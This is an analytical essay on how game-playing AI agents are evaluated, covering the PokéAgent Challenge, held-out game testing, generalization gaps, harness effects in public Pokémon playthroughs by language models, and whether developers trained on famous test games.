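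The PokéAgent Challenge, held in the second half of 2025, let developers prepare for a known game in any way they liked. More than 100 teams took part in its two competitions, according to *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026). One consisted of two-player battles, and the other was a race through the opening of the adventure game *Pokémon Emerald*.

In a Pokémon battle, each player brings a team of creatures and chooses a move or a substitution each turn. Neither player knows everything about the other's team, and many moves have random effects. The organisers gave entrants more than 4 million battles reconstructed from records of human play, plus 18 million that AI agents had played for training. They also released trained agents for entrants to build on.

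All the top entrants used reinforcement learning or search. PA-Agent won under the rules based on the first generation of Pokémon games. Its developers first trained it on human battles, then over six rounds replaced these with battles between AI agents until human play made up 10% of the data.

FoulPlay won under the ninth-generation rules with a search program that looked ten or more turns ahead on promising lines. It guessed what an opponent was hiding by using statistics on human players' choices, along with teams posted on forums. Pell would have recognised this as the programmer's analysis of the game. Those who care about mastery would reply that serious human competitors study the same statistics.

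Language models did worse, even with a harness that turned the battle into text and helped them search through possible moves. Karten and colleagues report that weaker models tended to "panic", following one small mistake with several more. Still, *PokéChamp* (2025) describes an earlier system that combined a language model with search, and estimates that it would rank in the top 10% to 30% of human players.

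The competition's time limits somewhat exaggerated the gap. Language models sometimes ran out of time and lost, or switched to a simpler method to avoid this. The organisers have since added a separate ranking with almost unlimited time, though they still describe the specialists as far ahead. Teams' starting materials also affected who reached the finals. Teams that built on the organisers' own reinforcement-learning agents took 13 of the 16 places, so the finalists were not 16 independently developed systems.

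In the *Emerald* race, agents had to play from the start of the game until they beat the first gym leader, an early boss. The game kept running while they computed their next moves. Six of the 22 teams finished.

| Player | Time | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 min | Practice |
| Heatz, the winner | 40 min 13 s | Scripts by a language model, then reinforcement learning |
| Average human player | 82 min 5 s | Ordinary play |
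| Best team using only a language model and harness | 89 min 17 s | No game-specific training of the model |

Heatz combined the two approaches. A language model divided the route into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained networks to imitate the scripts and used reinforcement learning to make them faster. This suggests that general knowledge can be a good starting point for targeted training.

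The ranking would have been different if the organisers had counted actions instead of time. Deepest, a team that used a language model and came fifth by time, finished in 649 actions. Heatz, the specialist, took 1,608 actions but chose each one much faster.

The organisers also gave their own language-model agent access to Pokémon wikis. It sometimes played worse because it found contradictory advice or followed instructions for a different version of the game. They left wiki access out of their final system. Guides may help human players more than they help some agents, so letting an agent read the guides does not necessarily put it on equal terms with humans.

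The competition shows that in 2025 targeted training was the better way to win at Pokémon. It is much weaker evidence of which agents were more general. PA-Agent faced teams and opponents it had not met before, including some strong agents that the organisers had kept private, so it did generalise within Pokémon battles. But nobody tested it on another game, and its network accepts only Pokémon battle data as input.

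The language models were not pure generalists either. Without a harness, they made almost no progress in *Emerald*, and with harnesses designed for writing software, they did badly over thousands of moves. They needed a harness built for the game, with route-finding tools and separate helpers for battles and gym puzzles. Karten and colleagues were therefore partly comparing how far developers had specialised each system, and whether they had done it in the network or in the software around it.

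Specialists have kept their lead in some other games during 2026, as SpireZero has in *Slay the Spire 2*. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), an agent that learned a card game by self-play won 92.2% of its games against language models. Those models were open-source, so the result does not show how the strongest models would have done.

### What developers have to report

Training on the test game is legitimate when developers disclose it, measure how much they did and limit their claims to what they tested. Karten and colleagues published the battles the specialist agents learned from, so other researchers can examine them. Researchers cannot examine the training data of the competition's language models, whose scores measure how well they play but not how much they trained on Pokémon.

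Developers also need a fair unit for measuring practice. The first Atari experiments trained agents for a fixed number of rounds, but Machado and colleagues point out that an agent that plays well survives longer, so it gets more practice from 5,000 rounds than one that keeps dying. They recommend counting frames, including those during which the agent repeats an action, and reporting scores at several points in training.

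The score also depends on when in training it is measured, because some agents reach a high score and then get worse. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reported the highest average that Agent57 reached during training, which is reasonable evidence that the method can produce a strong player. Machado and colleagues object to reporting the best score because it is biased upwards and hides how unstable the learning was. They prefer the average over the last rounds of training.

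How broad a claim the results can support depends on whether the claim is about a network or a learning method. PA-Agent's win supports a claim about one network in one form of Pokémon battle. Agent57's results support the broader claim that a single learning method can reach the human benchmark in 57 games, given enough time. But the method produced a separate player for each game, and the one that spent 41 years on *Skiing* would have to learn *Pong* from scratch.

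## The case for training on some games and testing on others

Under a third view, developers may train an agent on any number of games, including famous ones, as long as they test it on different ones. An agent could spend 41 years on *Skiing*, but only its results in games kept out of its training, such as *Pong*, would count.

This rule combines parts of the other views. The agent may have experience with other games, as people do when they pick up a new one, but it has not trained on the test game. Researchers have long tested image classifiers this way, on pictures kept out of training, but they were slower to do so with game-playing agents.

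### Scoring a method on a family of environments

In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues explained why the field needed such a rule. Researchers commonly tested a learning method on a single well-known environment, the game or simulation in which the agent acts, and reported how much reward it collected. Because a simulator produces unlimited data, they could try as many settings as they liked before the run they reported. They learned more about that environment with each trial, and the method they ended up with might work badly in others it was meant for. Whiteson and colleagues called this environment overfitting.

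Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The best strategy is well known, so a program with it built in would outscore every program that had to learn it. Nobody would present such a program as a learning method, but well-meaning researchers can build in some of the same knowledge without noticing, for instance when they choose how fast the agent should learn.

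Whiteson and colleagues proposed testing on a family of environments instead.

1. The evaluator defines the family and how likely each member is to come up.
2. The developer draws as many members as they like and tunes the method on them.
3. The evaluator draws new members for the test and combines the scores.

In one such test, an agent has to keep a helicopter hovering in a wind of unknown speed. The developer can practise with any number of winds, but tuning the agent on them doesn't reveal which wind the test will use.

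The proposal rests on a distinction between fitting and overfitting. A developer who tunes a controller to the whole range of winds it is likely to meet is fitting it to its purpose, which is always desirable. Overfitting means tuning it to the test at the expense of that purpose. By this standard, training on lookalikes of the ARC-AGI-3 games is overfitting, because that test is meant to represent unfamiliar games in general.

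Whiteson and colleagues also described a secret version of the test, for when the evaluator can't define the family exactly. The developer gets a fixed set of examples, and the evaluator tests the agent on others kept hidden. This gives better protection, but someone neutral has to run the test and keep the hidden examples secret. They thought that was feasible for a competition but probably not for comparing agents built years apart.

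### From held-out settings to hidden games

The early Atari experiments already contained a split of this kind. Like Bellemare and colleagues, Mnih and colleagues chose their settings on five games before turning to the rest. But the agents trained on every game they were scored on, so the split tested whether the developers' choices carried over to other games, not whether the agents could apply anything they had learned to games they hadn't trained on.

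The General Video Game AI competition, first held in 2014, came much closer to the secret test. The organisers divided simple arcade-style games into three sets. Entrants could study the first set freely and submit a program to be scored on the second without seeing its games. The organisers used a third set, also hidden, for the final ranking. The programs did not receive the rules, but in the main contest they could try out moves in a simulator and had about 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

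Hidden games kept developers from writing tricks for a particular title, but the simulator let programs rely on search, as in the Stanford competition. The contest also didn't necessarily produce general players. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, analysed results from the 2015 competition for 23 programs on 49 games, with five levels each. If the programs differed mainly in general ability, those that did well on one level should also have done well on most others. The average correlation between levels was only 0.106, where 1 would mean that every level ranked the programs identically.

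Hernández-Orallo concluded that the best programs were not really general-purpose players. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because some levels defeated every program, and the tiny random values he had to add to calculate correlations for those levels pull the average towards zero. But the result suggests that a program can win a contest on hidden games with specialised tricks that each work on some of them. An average score on held-out games can therefore hide the same unevenness as an average score on Atari.

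### The generalization gap

Researchers measure how much of an agent's skill fails to carry over with the generalization gap:

generalization gap = training score − held-out score

An agent that finishes 90% of its training levels and 60% of new ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. A small gap isn't enough by itself to show that an agent generalizes well, since an agent that fails every level has a gap of zero.

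A high training score is little help in predicting how far an agent's score will drop in testing. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents with perfect training scores could have drastically different test scores. It also found that adding randomness to the game, as sticky actions do, did not necessarily prevent or even reveal overfitting.

In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels, to measure how much worse agents do on levels they haven't trained on. They trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but it was substantial with fewer than 4,000 levels and had not quite disappeared at 16,000. The agent that did best on new levels had trained on a practically unlimited supply.

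Their next benchmark, Procgen (2019), extended the experiment to 16 generated games. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and in some they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training on more levels eventually raised the training score too, so variety helped the agents learn as well as generalise.

These figures come from fairly small networks trained from scratch, so they don't show how much variety a current model needs. They also cover only new levels of the same game. A program can easily generate 10,000 levels of CoinRun, but nobody has 10,000 varied commercial games to repeat the experiment with.

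The gap between training and test scores is also harder to interpret when they come from different games. If an agent completes 50% of its tasks in a training game and 30% in a test game, the test tasks may simply be harder. The tester needs a reference for each game, such as the scores of human newcomers or of an agent that trained on that game.

### Current generalist agents

Developers of recent generalist agents have used held-out games in different ways. The table compares SIMA 2, NitroGen and the agent ByteDance described in *Game-TARS* (2025).

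| Agent | Games used in training | Held-out tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | 7 commercial games and 3 research environments | ASKA and Minecraft, among others | More than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1 in both |
| Game-TARS | About 500 | Four browser games, a version of *Doom* and a simple 3D simulator | Beat human newcomers in two of the browser games |
| NitroGen | More than 1,000 | One game at a time, followed by training on that game | Up to 52% better than an agent trained from scratch |

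SIMA 2's result is the most direct evidence that an agent can carry its skills into a new game. Its predecessor could do only two types of task in *Minecraft*, digging up dirt and fighting spiders. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, an adventure game with an unfamiliar suction tool, while a person told it what to do. According to DeepMind's announcement of SIMA 2, the agent could apply what it had learned about "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another, which is an example of what may carry over.

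DeepMind then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, with Gemini scoring its attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent's scores rose above the threshold for success and in some cases passed those of human players. This shows that the agent can learn a new game without human demonstrations. But ASKA is no longer held out for the version that practised, so that version's later scores are evidence of learning from practice, not of skill at a game it hasn't played before.

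Game-TARS trained on over 20,000 hours of play. Its best-known results are in Minecraft, where a small version of the model completed 72% of tasks that involved exploring and handling objects. Minecraft was part of its training data, so these results show that it could carry out new tasks in a familiar game. The Minecraft experiments are more useful for measuring how much other games help. Adding 200 billion tokens (small units of text or image) of data from other games raised the success rate from 42% to 65%. The other games evidently helped, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of having more data.

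In the browser games, *Game-TARS* compared the agent's best result from at least five runs with the best scores of at least four people who had never played them. The agent did better than the people at jumping and flying, though the games paused while it chose its moves. In the *Doom* tests, it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on nearly every map, but newer models have long since replaced all three.

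NitroGen's headline scores are harder to use here because the agent may have seen some of the test games in its training videos. For a cleaner test, its developers removed one game from the data, trained the agent on the rest, and then trained it further on a limited amount of play from the missing game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on that limited play. This measures whether earlier experience makes a new game easier to learn, but not whether the agent can play the game without that further training.

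In a 3D action role-playing game, *NitroGen* reports relative improvements of 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but only 5% in tasks specific to that game. In a second game, whose visual style and mechanics were less common in the training data, the average improvement was 10%.

Training on a thousand games did not by itself make NitroGen good at new ones. *OmniGameArena* (June 2026) tested it without further training on seven newly built single-player games, and it scored between 0 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Open-P2P, another agent released in 2026 that learned from recorded play, scored between 0 and 0.10, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored between 0.13 and 0.72. NitroGen was at a disadvantage in some of these games because it cannot follow written instructions. But it also got only 3% of the way through a two-dimensional obstacle course on average, even though platform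 games made up 18% of its training hours.

### Games the language model has read about

Holding a game out for testing is straightforward when developers control all the training data. NitroGen's developers had a list of the games in their videos and could remove one. The agent could then have known about that game only through its image-reading component, which came already trained.

SIMA 2's developers could not remove what Gemini had already learned about Minecraft, and they chose the game partly to see how far the agent could rely on that knowledge. They intended ASKA to be the unfamiliar game, but an unfinished version had been on sale since June 2024, about 17 months before DeepMind announced SIMA 2. Gemini's training data may therefore have included material about ASKA, depending on when that data ended.

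Comparing the results in the two games can't by itself show how much the reading helped, because human newcomers did worse in Minecraft than in ASKA, so the tasks were not equally hard. DeepMind also placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds that another of its models, Genie 3, had just generated. Nobody could have written about these worlds, but DeepMind reported no success rates for them, only examples of the agent's behaviour, mostly walking to places.

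Minecraft is still a reasonable held-out game for testing skill with the controls, which the untuned Gemini models mostly lacked. It is a poor test of whether an agent can work out unfamiliar rules, because the model may already have learned some of Minecraft's rules, such as which materials make a pickaxe.

The problem will probably grow as developers turn to larger games. Moufarek and Bolton wrote in August 2026 that DeepMind would begin its next research programme in an offline copy of *EVE Online*, a space game that thousands of people have played together since 2003. Developers can keep an agent from practising on that game, but they would have to retrain the underlying language model to remove two decades of players' advice about it. Agents without a language model avoid this problem, but the ones tested so far have done much worse on new games.

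### Training on *Sokoban* and testing on *Tetris*

A smaller experiment in *lmgame-Bench* shows more precisely what carries over from training on one game. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion adjustable values. One copy trained on *Sokoban* puzzles with a 6×6 board and the other on a simplified *Tetris*. The researchers then tested both copies on the two games and several other tasks.

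| Test | Original model | Trained on *Sokoban* | Trained on *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| *Sokoban*, 8×8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| *Tetris*, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| *Tetris*, two types of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

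Training on *Sokoban* almost doubled the score on the easiest version of *Tetris*, but this gain was only about a fifth of the gain from training on *Tetris* itself. Training on *Sokoban* hardly helped on *Tetris* with two types of piece. Even within *Sokoban*, most of the gain disappeared on a larger board.

The shopping result is more surprising, because choosing products has little to do with pushing boxes. *lmgame-Bench* takes it as a sign that skills from grid games help with practical decisions. A simpler explanation is that both games gave the model practice at acting over many turns and answering in the required format, both of which WebShop requires. The mathematics score was already close to 90%, so it had little room to improve. The fall in the database score suggests that the training also did some harm.

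*Sokoban* and *Tetris* are both famous, so the model's earlier training data certainly included descriptions of them. The experiment held *Tetris* out of the targeted training only. But the original model had the same earlier training, so the difference between the columns is still a fair measure of what the targeted training added.

### How different the held-out game must be

The main difficulty with this view is that "a different game" can mean almost anything.

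| Held-out test | What usually stays the same | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New level | Controls, rules and appearance | The agent did not just memorise its training levels |
| Sequel | Most controls and many rules | The skill survives a moderate update |
| Clone | Rules, under new names and pictures | The agent does not depend on appearance |
| New genre | Perhaps only the keyboard or gamepad | The agent can use broad skills or learn new ones |

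The labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. SpireZero won less than half as often with one character after an update to the game it had trained on, while some sequels change little besides the story. A clone is easy to recognise for an agent that receives the positions of all the pieces as text, but may be very hard to recognise for a network that has learned to react to particular colours. Whether two games are similar therefore depends partly on how the agent perceives them.

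A small change in the rules can also matter more than a new layout. In one of the *OmniGameArena* games, the player has to stay on a floor whose tiles drop away one at a time. Language models practised it for ten rounds and wrote themselves advice after each. Claude Opus 4.7's best advice tripled its survival time in the original game but cut it by 76% when tiles fell in clusters, because the advice favoured standing still. GPT-5.5's advice was to move briefly and then look again, which increased its survival time in the altered game by 79%.

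Developers should follow Whiteson and colleagues and decide what they want to claim before they choose the test games. Testing an agent on new levels is enough for a claim about one game, and testing it on survival games it did not train on is enough for a claim about survival games. A claim that an agent can play games in general is harder to test, because there is no agreed list of all games, or agreement on how much each should count. Drawing the test games at random from a large shop's catalogue would at least stop developers from choosing games that suit their agent.

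One or two held-out games can show that some transfer is possible, but not how well an agent would usually do. A tester needs enough games to see whether the agent fails at whole types of them. The average score in the General Video Game AI competition could hide such failures.

ASKA illustrates both problems. SIMA 2's developers chose the game themselves, and *SIMA 2* acknowledges that it shares gathering, crafting, building and combat with the training games. One of those games, Valheim, is a survival game about Vikings, like ASKA. Developers could measure how much training on similar games helps by removing every survival game from the training data, retraining the agent and repeating the test. If the agent's score in ASKA hardly fell, that would be much better evidence that it could cope with games unlike those it had trained on.

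## Why developers favour famous games

Developers who can choose their test games often pick famous ones, for sensible reasons. Most people have some idea what it takes to finish *Pokémon*, but a developer whose agent beat *Gambonanza* would have to explain the game first. Famous games also come with working emulators, detailed wikis and other people's code. For example, David Hershey, the Anthropic employee behind the livestream Claude Plays Pokémon, published a basic version of his harness, and other people soon used it to test rival models.

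Famous games also attract an audience. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, people have tried language models on many other games, but none has drawn nearly as much interest as Pokémon. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its announcement covered software engineering, drug design and genomics, and mentioned Pokémon only in one sentence and a video caption. But ThePrint, an Indian news site, headlined its story *Anthropic’s most powerful AI model can win a Pokémon game* (2026).

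### Ninety points on ten games

Suppose a company's agent averages 40 out of 100 on ten famous games and 42 on 990 obscure ones. The company spends a year on the famous games and raises their average to 90, while the obscure ones stay at 42. It announces a score of 90. The average over all 1,000 games is

(10 × 90 + 990 × 42) / 1,000 = 42.48

The agent's average score was 41.98 a year earlier, so it has risen by half a point. Improving by one point at every game would have raised the average twice as much, but would have received little news coverage.

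The example assumes that nothing the agent learned from the ten games helps it play the others, which is probably too pessimistic. For example, training on *Sokoban* improved a model's score at simple *Tetris*. If the year's work had also raised the agent's score on each obscure game by half a point, the overall gain would have nearly doubled. The calculation also counts every game equally, but a company whose customers want an agent for Minecraft could reasonably give Minecraft more weight.

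A company can produce the same distortion without training the model, by building a harness around one game's obstacles. The public Pokémon runs show how much difference this can make.

### From Claude 3.7 to the 2026 completions

In *Pokémon Red* and the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue*, the player explores the Kanto region, wins eight badges from gym leaders and finally fights a group of champions called the Elite Four. Anthropic publicised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress in *Red* in February 2025. In Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, Hershey said he wanted to understand how Claude copes with very long tasks.

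The harness for Claude's Pokémon run gave it annotated screenshots, data from the game's memory, a tool that walked to any reachable spot on the screen, and a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. Bradshaw (2025) reported in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that by April the run then under way had used about 215,000 actions and Claude had only three badges.

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built a different harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro and set it to play *Blue*. His page about the project, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), describes what it supplied:

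- a screenshot with a grid over it, plus the player's position and other data from the game's memory
- a text map that filled in as Gemini explored
- one helper for planning routes and another for puzzles that involve pushing boulders
- an observer that reviewed the play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next

The helpers and the observer were also copies of Gemini, and the observer based its suggestions on information Gemini had already learned about the game. Gemini finished *Blue* in May 2025. The run took more than 800 hours, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon*. Zhang had changed the harness repeatedly during that run, so he started again with the improved version, and the second run took 406 hours.

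Other models have since completed Pokémon games. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives step counts for two OpenAI models, and Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* describes the GPT-5 stream. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* covers Gemini 3 Pro. The table lists the main completions after Gemini's first, up to September 2026.

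| Model | Game | Finished | Length | What the harness supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | *Red* | August 2025 | 6,470 steps (o3 took 18,184) | Screenshots, a map and a list of goals |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Crystal* | After *Blue* | 17 days, 1.88 billion tokens | Screenshots, data from memory and a way to write new tools |
| Gemini, reduced harness | *Blue* | About March 2026 | Not reported | No ready-made map or helpers, but it could write scripts |
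| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | May 2026 | Not reported | Marked walkable tiles, notes, a zoom tool and saved screenshots |
| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | By June 2026 | Not reported | Screenshots, without maps or navigation aids |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *FireRed* | By July 2026 | Not reported | Screenshots only |
| Jev | *Red* | September 2026 | Under a week | A list of choices, plus coaching from Claude Opus 5 |

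*FireRed* is a remake of *Red*, so six of the seven runs took place in Kanto. The runs' lengths are hard to compare even within one game, because a step is one turn of the model, which can include several button presses. A harness that allows longer sequences of presses lowers the count without any improvement in play. TechRadar mistakenly described GPT-5's 6,470 steps as steps walked by the character.

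### What the model did and what the builder did

Zhang credited the harness when asked why Gemini was so far ahead of Claude in 2025. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) recounts a supporting finding from Google DeepMind's own report. Gemini played about as well when it could not see the screen, because the harness supplied enough information as text. Difficulty reading the screen held every model back at the time, and Zhang had largely solved that problem.

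With less help, the models looked much more alike. Bradshaw wrote that without a refined harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to leave the bedroom where the game begins. *Research Notes* (2025), which describes runs of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 based on Hershey's published code, also stresses that the results depended heavily on the harness.

The cleanest way to separate the model's contribution from the harness's is to change one and keep the other fixed. Nobody has done this rigorously for a whole game, though some public runs come fairly close. Bradshaw estimated that a proper test would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models.

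On the Claude stream, the main change was the model. Opus 4.5 spent over 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor, and another 112,000 in a mansion. It then got stuck in Victory Road, the last cave, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in about 30,000 steps but was stuck there for months because it did not recognise the switches. Opus 4.7 recognised them and finished the game.

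Before that last run, Hershey had added the zoom tool and the saved screenshots, and had let Claude press more buttons in one turn. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, so the model's better vision was probably decisive. The evidence that it played faster is weaker. One viewer thought it would look slower than Opus 4.6 if someone counted button presses. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away an item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier models had used Dig to escape caves when they were confused, which undid their progress. No one knows how those models would have done with the new harness.

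Zhang gave Gemini less help in later runs. In the reduced-harness run, it finished *Blue* without the map, the route planner or the boulder helper, though it could still write Python scripts to find its way. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, the harness in *Crystal* did not allow the long button sequences needed to rename a Pokémon, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a tool that did. A tool the model writes is mostly the model's achievement, although Zhang had decided to let it write tools.

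Fable 5 appears to have needed little help from the builder of its harness. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* says that earlier Claude models struggled with *FireRed* even with extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone. Anthropic did not publish the harness or the number of steps or attempts.

The blogger qingze tried to reproduce the beginning of the run. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a harness that gave the model one screenshot per turn, its own notes and summaries, and a tool for pressing buttons. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This single run covered only one of eight badges, but it makes Anthropic's description of the harness more credible. Such checks are useful because builders use the term "vision-only" loosely. Of the nine open-source Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined, only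 one gave the model nothing but screenshots.

The replication also shows that a minimal harness can't remove a model's prior knowledge of a game. Fable 5 mentioned Oak's Parcel in its notes 141 turns before it received that item in the game. The blogger had supplied no walkthrough, so the model had evidently learned parts of one in training.

The most recent run in the table is the hardest to credit to any one contributor. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev is not a language model and picks its actions from a list of choices. Whoever designed the list did part of the work, and Claude Opus 5 coached Jev when it got stuck. The win is a result for the whole combination and is little evidence of how Jev would do alone.

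### How companies present the results

Builders have usually been more careful about these runs than the companies whose models they used. Zhang asked people not to treat his stream as a benchmark, but BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, celebrated the win on X. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, had earlier compared Gemini's five badges with the next best model's three, though he noted that the harnesses differed. Google DeepMind then used the stream as a case study in its report on the Gemini 2.X models.

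OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in *Pokémon FireRed* as a reason to find the model's low score on the benchmark's unfamiliar puzzle games surprising. But a model could well do better at a game described in thousands of guides than at one described in none. A stronger example in the article is GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*. That game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, although players had written plenty about the first *Slay the Spire* by then.

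Companies have kept choosing famous games. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon had killed Minecraft's final boss, the Ender Dragon. The agents played on the Easy setting, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*.

### Whether anyone trained on Pokémon

A language model's win at Pokémon is interesting mainly because people assume that nobody built the model to play it. Specialised programs had already beaten the game. A scripted bot finished *Red* in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning also finished it in February 2025, helped by rewards its developers had tailored to particular places in the game. If a language model won after similar training, we would learn much less about how well it would play other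 games.

There is no direct public evidence that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI trained their models on Pokémon. In announcing these runs, the companies didn't say whether they had. Anthropic came closest in February 2025, when it credited Claude's progress in *Red* partly to "agent training", a phrase that could cover almost any practice at long tasks.

Anthropic sometimes addresses this question for other tasks. In the Fable 5 announcement, it states that it did not explicitly train its models for a test about designing viral shells, but it says nothing similar about *FireRed*. That is no reason to conclude that it trained on the game, though a similar one-sentence statement would have settled the question.

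Outsiders have had to guess whether Anthropic trained its models to play games. *Training VLMs to use vision-only inputs to play games* treats Fable 5's win as a scaled-up version of its own work, which trained a small open model to play games from images. That work shows such training is possible, but the paper is inferring that Anthropic did it. Under the LessWrong post on Opus 4.7, one reader thought it would have made sense for Anthropic to train on Pokémon after so much publicity. Another replied that, if so, the company would have done it sooner, and that Claude's improvement had been gradual.

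A second experiment by the same blogger, qingze, is suggestive but can't settle the question. *The Brave Wanderer* describes giving Fable 5 the same harness and the same 2,000 turns in *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game from January 2026 with few or no guides. The model made as much progress as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in *FireRed*. Targeted training on official Pokémon games would produce a gap like this, but so would ordinary pretraining on walkthroughs. The fan-made game also begins with a harder maze, and the model played each game only once.

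The cause hardly matters for predicting how Fable 5 would play an unfamiliar game. It matters more for judging the company, because walkthroughs get into pretraining data unintentionally, while targeted training is a decision a company can disclose.

### Live opponents on Kaggle

Kaggle Game Arena also tests models on famous games, but does so by having the models play one another. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, opened it in August 2025 with a chess tournament between language models. They later added poker and *Werewolf*, a party game in which players try to work out who is lying. In chess, models receive the position as text and have to choose moves without help from a chess program.

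Live opponents protect against memorised solutions. A chess opponent can leave the known openings after a few moves, and no stored sequence covers every reply, so a program like the Brute would be useless. The test also has no maximum score. Opponents improve as the models do, and a developer can't prepare for one fixed set of answers.

Even in live play, a famous game isn't new to a model. The internet holds millions of recorded chess games, along with opening manuals and endgame tables, and a model that remembers more of this material has an advantage in every match. Poker players have also published a great deal of strategy. In the PokéAgent Challenge, FoulPlay won live battles partly by using statistics on human players.

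Targeted training is even easier in chess than in Pokémon. Free programs play far better than any person, so a developer can use one to mark the best move in ten million positions, then train a language model on the results. The model would deserve its higher chess ranking, but its matches would not show that it had improved only at chess.

A model's rating also depends on its opponents, so it can lead the table because the others are weak. In poker it can also lead for a while because it had good cards, so organisers need a very large number of hands. Ranking models on several games makes it harder to do well by preparing for just one. This helps less when all the games are well known, since a company can prepare for each.

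### The value of failing at a famous game

In *Measuring AGI*, ARC Prize president Kamradt (2025) objected to the Pokémon runs because models had already been trained on a lot of material about the games.

Defenders of famous games can accept this and still find them useful, because the argument is much weaker when the agent loses. A model that fails at an obscure game may have lacked information that no one could have guessed. That explanation is unlikely for *Pokémon Red*. GPT-5 could recite how to get past the guards before it started playing, and Claude's developers could be confident that their model had read about the key card. If a model still can't finish the game, it must lack something else. Failure is even stronger evidence of this when the company has optimised the model for the game.

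The Claude runs produced several diagnoses of this kind. Viewers first blamed Opus 4.6's trouble in Victory Road on poor vision. But one viewer who had followed its reasoning closely pointed out that it often noticed the switch looked different from the other tiles, then dismissed it as decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. So the model also had problems with reasoning and memory, which a developer would want to know about even for work unrelated to games.

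Developers still have to consider the harness, the software around the model, when they diagnose a failure. A model can fail because the harness discards what the model has learned, as OpenAI found with ARC-AGI-3. Some of what a model remembers about a game is also wrong, so having plenty of information about the game is not always an advantage. To find the cause of a failure, a developer has to read the logs and try again with one thing changed.

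Famous games become less useful for finding weaknesses as models stop failing at them. In early 2025, a few hours of Claude Plays Pokémon revealed serious weaknesses in vision, navigation and memory. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can now finish *FireRed* from screenshots, so developers looking for the same weaknesses have to study how many turns a model wastes or give it a game it knows less about.

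## Finding out what a model already knows about a game

Developers have to find out what a model knows about games before they can give it one it knows less about. Companies keep their training data private, so outside researchers test the model itself. They can ask it to name a game from a picture, recite the game's script or answer questions about it. They can also check its reasoning for facts that nobody gave it.

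### Naming a game from a screenshot

The quickest check is to show a model a screenshot and ask which game it comes from. *OmniGameArena* did this for its twelve new games and for three older benchmarks, and also asked the model to describe how each game works. The older benchmarks included *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a set of six games ranging from simple grid puzzles to the very hard dungeon game *NetHack*, and Orak, which uses twelve existing video games. The paper doesn't specify which model was tested, only that it was a representative one such as Gemini.

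| Benchmark | Games | Named from a screenshot | Mechanics described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| *lmgame-Bench* | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| *OmniGameArena* | 12 | 0% | 50% |

If a model names a game correctly, its training data almost certainly included something about that game. The correct name doesn't show how much the model learned or how useful that knowledge is. A model that recognises *NetHack* may have learned the rules but can't have learned the map, because a program generates new levels for every run. The detective game *Ace Attorney* has the same story every time, so a model that recognises it may have learned who the culprit is.

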